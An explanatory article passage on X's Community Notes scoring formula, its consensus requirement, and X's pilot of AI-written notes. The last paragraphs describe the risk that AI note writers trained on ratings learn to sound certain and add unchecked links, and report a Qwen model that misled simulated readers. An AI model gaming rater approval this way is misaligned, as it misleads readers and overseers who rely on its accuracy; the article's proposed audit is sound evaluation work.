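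predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average rating, and iᵤ measures how generously rater u rates. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint, which the system infers from past ratings. The remaining term, iₙ, measures the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and X normally requires it to reach about 0.40.

In an example where μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, 80 per cent of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest have −1. A partisan note with iₙ = 0.15 and fₙ = 0.45 gets a rating of 0.90 from the majority and 0 from the minority, for an average of 0.72. A neutral note with iₙ = 0.41 and fₙ = 0 gets 0.71 from everyone. Only the neutral note appears, even though the partisan note has the higher average.

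X and Meta cite evidence that people share posts 50 to 61 per cent less when they carry a note. Those figures cover only notes that appeared, and the charity Full Fact told the committee that most proposed notes never appear because they need a consensus. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* adds that notes often reach viral posts later than traditional fact-checks do, and that many notes cite the fact-checking organisations whose funding Meta was cutting. Notes also work poorly against hatred that makes no factual claim.

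AI could help with the delay. In July 2025 X began a pilot in which AI programs propose notes and people still rate them. The programs can draft a correction within minutes and cover many more posts than volunteers do. X staff and academic co-authors also proposed training the programs on the ratings their notes receive. They acknowledged that a polished but misleading note might pass if helpfulness and accuracy diverge.

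The scoring method protects against only part of this. Ratings depend on a note's accuracy, politics and polish. Comparing raters with opposing views filters out the effect of politics, because raters on opposing sides disagree about it. Both sides like polish, so it raises iₙ just as accuracy does. An AI writer trained on iₙ could learn to sound certain and to add links that few raters open. El and Zou's Qwen model learned something similar from simulated readers who could not check its figures.

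Raters on X are probably harder to mislead than those simulated readers, since they can open the sources and see competing notes. X could test whether that is enough by giving professional fact-checkers a random sample of AI-written notes without showing them the ratings. If the notes' ratings rose from month to month but their accuracy did not, the AI writers would be learning to write notes that raters favour.
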